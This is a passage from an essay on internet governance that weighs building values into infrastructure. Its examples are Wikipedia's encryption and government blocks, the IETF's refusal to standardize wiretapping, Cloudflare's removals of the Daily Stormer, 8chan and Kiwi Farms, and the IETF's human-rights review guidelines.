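2. The government still controls the network operators on its territory, so it can block the whole encyclopedia or disconnect the country.
3. It would rather do this than leave the article available.
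4. Readers then lose everything instead of one article, so they would have been better off with a design that allowed finer control.

Step 3 is the weak step because it depends on how much the government is willing to lose. Wikipedia provided a rough test when it began encrypting all its traffic in June 2015. That August, Russia ordered a block on an article about a form of cannabis. Some providers blocked the entire site, and the regulator backed down within about a day. Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center found less censorship of Wikipedia a year after the change than before it. But Turkey blocked every language edition from 2017 to 2020, and in 2019 China extended its block from the Chinese edition to all of them. If governments could still have blocked single articles, Turkish readers might have kept access to the rest of Wikipedia, but selective censorship would have stayed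 easy everywhere else.

A government that can block traffic selectively may still prepare to cut off access entirely. Cloudflare (2022) describes how Russia made internet providers install equipment for monitoring and blocking traffic, and over the same period created the means to disconnect the country from the global internet.

### A request for wiretaps

The IETF faced this choice in 1999, when telephone calls were starting to move onto the internet. Some engineers working on a standard for telephone switches asked whether to include wiretapping features. US law treated a phone company as compliant if it followed a published standard from an industry body, so an IETF standard would have been valuable. *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept*, a message that opened the debate, asked whether the IETF should do the work itself if somebody was going to do it anyway, so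 that it could at least make the features as secure as possible and provide for reliable audits.

Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list on the question, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. Many argued against the features and very few argued strongly for them, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained in a show of hands.

The IETF (2000) declined to build wiretapping features into its protocols, mostly for practical reasons. Wiretapping laws differ between countries, so a worldwide body was the wrong place to implement them. The features would also make protocols more complex, and complexity tends to create security flaws. Police could already intercept a great deal of unencrypted traffic with existing equipment. The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping was wrong, because its members disagreed and because nobody can detect the morality of an act "on the wire".

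The IETF also argued that a wiretapping feature weakens a system even when nobody uses it. A system with a hidden tap is private only while the tap stays off. In this reference's terms, adding the feature turns secrecy from an embedded property into an open one. The IETF warned that people would use such tools for purposes their designers never intended. In 2004 and 2005, intruders activated the interception functions in Vodafone Greece's switches and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, US officials said that hackers linked to China had broken into American phone companies and copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests.

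Neither case involved an IETF standard, because the IETF's refusal had not stopped others from building wiretaps. The mobile industry wrote its own interception standards, and in October 2004 Cisco, which makes network equipment, published a design. Fred Baker, who had chaired the IETF when it refused, was one of the design's three authors, according to a message from Baker (2005) in *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged*. Publishing the design fit the IETF's policy, which encouraged people to publish wiretapping designs so that others could look for flaws. Cisco's design included a note explaining why the IETF would not make it a standard.

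The outcome was close to a compromise between the two positions. Countries that wanted wiretaps had companies add them to particular networks, so no government had to disconnect anything to get them. But the IETF lost any say in how securely others built the taps.

### Cloudflare and three websites

Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors. It delivers pages faster and absorbs denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic to knock it offline. By 2022 more than a fifth of the web relied on it. Campaigners who wanted Cloudflare to drop a site were asking it to use its position as a control point against one customer, not to change a protocol.

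In August 2017 Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, explained in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* that the site's staff had claimed Cloudflare secretly shared their ideology. In an email to employees, quoted in New America's *Toeing the Line Between Censorship and Content Moderation* (2017), he wrote more bluntly that he had simply "had enough" of the people behind the site. Yet he publicly called the decision dangerous, because a few large companies could end up deciding what stays online. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also warned of the precedent (Morris, *Daily Stormer Takedown Is ‘Dangerous’ for Free Speech, Says Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2017). The site soon returned with a competitor's help and later boasted of having more readers than ever.

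Two years later, a gunman killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas, after apparently posting a statement on the message board 8chan. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Prince linked the board to two earlier attacks and called such platforms "lawless by design". He expected 8chan to find another provider, and it came back under the name 8kun.

*Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* (Prince and Starzak, 31 August 2022) concluded that Cloudflare should not have the power to withdraw its security services because of what customers say. It compared those services to a telephone company, which does not cut off customers for saying hateful things. Three days later, Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members stalked and harassed people. A transgender activist in Canada had started a campaign against the forum after one of its members made a false report that sent armed police to her home.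 *Blocking Kiwifarms* (Cloudflare, 2022) denies that the company acted directly because of the campaign. It cites an "immediate threat to human life" and says that the danger was growing faster than the police were responding.

In *No Easy Way Out*, Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) measured what happened next, using the forum's 10.1 million public posts, messages from its Telegram channels and estimates of its web traffic.

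| Date in 2022 | Event | Effect on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Cloudflare withdraws | Activity falls by about 20%, but the forum stays online at a Russian address |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, withdraws | The Russian address stops working |
| 18 September | All the forum's addresses fail | No activity for about a week |
| 27 September | The forum returns | Stable for almost a month |
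| 23 October | Zayo, a major network operator, blocks it | Offline for about another week |
| 30 October | The forum returns again | Mostly stable until the study ends in December |

By the end of 2022, the forum had about half its previous activity and traffic. Roughly 87% of casual users had left, but half the core members remained. This is a substantial effect, and it took many companies to achieve. These figures may overstate the benefit to victims, because the researchers counted posts and visits rather than attacks on people, and the most committed members were the most likely to stay. Vu and colleagues doubt that blocking a dispersed community will work very well unless the authorities can stop the people who run it.

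### Who elected the engineers?

Prince conceded that commercial success did not give Cloudflare the "political legitimacy" to decide which content is good or bad. The IETF's engineers are unelected too. People who favour fixed values can reply that the Universal Declaration provides some of the missing legitimacy, and that leaving a question open is also a decision by unelected engineers. The designers of the X Window System, for example, made such a decision when they let every program read what users typed into the others.

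These replies work better for protocols than for Cloudflare. An encryption protocol prevents even its designers from reading messages, so it gives them no new power over anyone. Cloudflare judged customers one at a time, for a different reason each time: a false claim about the company, then a pattern of massacres, then an emergency. Customers could not have worked out the rule in advance, although Prince argued that people are entitled to know the rules of a system they join.

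### Could a censor use the same rule?

Prince and Starzak say that after Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer and 8chan, authoritarian governments made many more attempts to get it to drop human rights organizations, often quoting the company's justification back to it. They give no figures, and Cloudflare had an interest in finding reasons to refuse such requests.

The company could have kept refusing these governments while dropping violent sites. Strict neutrality would not have protected it from pressure, since the French and Italian authorities used legal orders to demand that it block pirate sites. Still, each time a company voluntarily drops a site, it becomes harder for it to argue that it cannot or should not drop another.

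The risk of reuse depends on what the rule does. A censor gains nothing from the removal of export ciphers, because that only closed off a way to attack people. Age checks and blocking systems are riskier because a later government can change who or what they exclude.

### Too far away to judge

Because Cloudflare's security service could not remove individual threatening posts from Kiwi Farms, it could only stop serving the whole forum, including threads that had nothing to do with harassment. Prince and Starzak argue that the organizations closest to the content are best placed to judge it, and that broad takedowns can cause a lot of unintended damage.

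*Keeping the Lights On*, a 2026 report from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which fights antisemitism, replies that this argument assumes site owners and hosting companies act in good faith. The owner of a site dedicated to terrorism will not moderate it, and some hosting companies make a business of ignoring the law. Blocking such a site entirely may not be a mistake. This is convincing for the two Islamic State propaganda sites that ADL found using Cloudflare, but less so for a forum with mixed content.

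ADL also links users of WatchPeopleDie, a forum for videos of real deaths, to at least six attacks that killed 12 people in about two years. The forum claims some five million registered users, and the attacks might have happened without it. Still, the links help explain why ADL thinks waiting for the site's owner is unacceptable. But ADL goes too far when it calls withdrawing infrastructure the only effective remedy, given how quickly the Daily Stormer and Kiwi Farms returned.

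### Hard to undo

A mistake in a widely used design can last for decades. *Value system in the achitecture* (Moonesamy, 2016), a message to an IETF mailing list, gives DNS as an example. Anyone who dislikes DNS can use another naming system in principle, but too much of the internet depends on it for that to be a real choice. A society that changed its mind about a value built into its infrastructure could also be left without a practical alternative.

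Permanence is part of the purpose of protecting basic rights, because a protection that the next government can easily remove is not worth much. Leaving a protection out is also hard to reverse, as shown by the slow spread of DNSSEC, which adds authentication to the domain name system. The difficulty of reversal is therefore a good reason to limit built-in rules to a few well-tested ones, but not to exclude them entirely.

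### People who have no say

The main objection to leaving safety rules out of infrastructure is that the people who get hurt may have no say in the rules others choose. The activist whom Kiwi Farms targeted had not agreed to the forum's rules, and she could not protect herself by choosing a different provider or filter.

Cloudflare usually says that victims should go to the police, the courts or the site's host. But during the Kiwi Farms emergency, the company acknowledged that legal process was too slow and that infrastructure companies and the authorities had no procedure for acting together quickly. The activist got a response after nearly 3,900 people had joined her campaign on Twitter. Most victims could not organize a campaign like that. Even the ADL, with all its resources, got no substantive reply to three of its complaints about extremist sites.

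A rule in the protocol would not have helped her, because no protocol can recognize a harassment campaign. She needed someone with the authority to judge the threat within hours and bind every provider the forum might turn to. Leaving policy out of the mechanism is easier to defend when such an authority exists.

### What standards bodies do now

The IETF has moved some way towards the first position. In 2014 it declared mass surveillance an attack that protocols should resist. Nottingham's *The Internet is for End Users*, published by the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) in 2020, sets out a more general principle, that the IETF should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. His definition of end users includes people who never touch the system, such as someone in a photograph it processes, so it seems to cover the targets of Kiwi Farms.

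Nottingham also answers part of the legitimacy objection. He admits that engineers have no special insight into what is good for users, and wants them to seek out affected communities instead of waiting for them to attend IETF meetings. Where a design would help people in one country and endanger people in another, he advises designing for the worst environment, because "if a user can be harmed, they probably will be, somewhere." But the document is advice, not a standard, and each working group still decides what counts as harm. When both sides are end users, such as a harasser and a victim, it offers little guidance beyond minimizing the damage.

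*Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations*, published by Grover and ten Oever in September 2024, sets out a more detailed method. Its 21 sets of questions cover subjects from encryption to support for different languages. Reviewers ask, for example, whether a protocol creates choke points that a censor could use, and whether users can find out that a page has been blocked and why. They can work through the questions, read a draft for likely effects, interview experts or affected people, or study the software in use. The guidelines come from a research group associated with the IETF, and no working group has to follow them.

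Grover and ten Oever's advice also favours some victims over others. They ask whether a protocol can help an injured person obtain a remedy without harming anyone else's rights, but they think a feature that identifies individuals would most likely be inconsistent with human rights, because it would take away everyone's anonymity. Leaving out such a feature protects a dissident from the police, but a victim of harassment who wants to identify an anonymous attacker has to find another way to do so.

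Nobody seems to have measured whether these reviews make people safer. Grover and ten Oever call the methods "still quite nascent" and give no figures for how often a review has changed a protocol. They warn that a review late in the process is less likely to lead to significant changes. Researchers could check that by using the IETF's published drafts and mailing lists to count how many of the reviewers' recommendations reached the final text, then comparing early reviews with late ones. Measuring the effect on users would be much harder, since a protocol may take years to spread and the companies that deploy it can add or remove protections.
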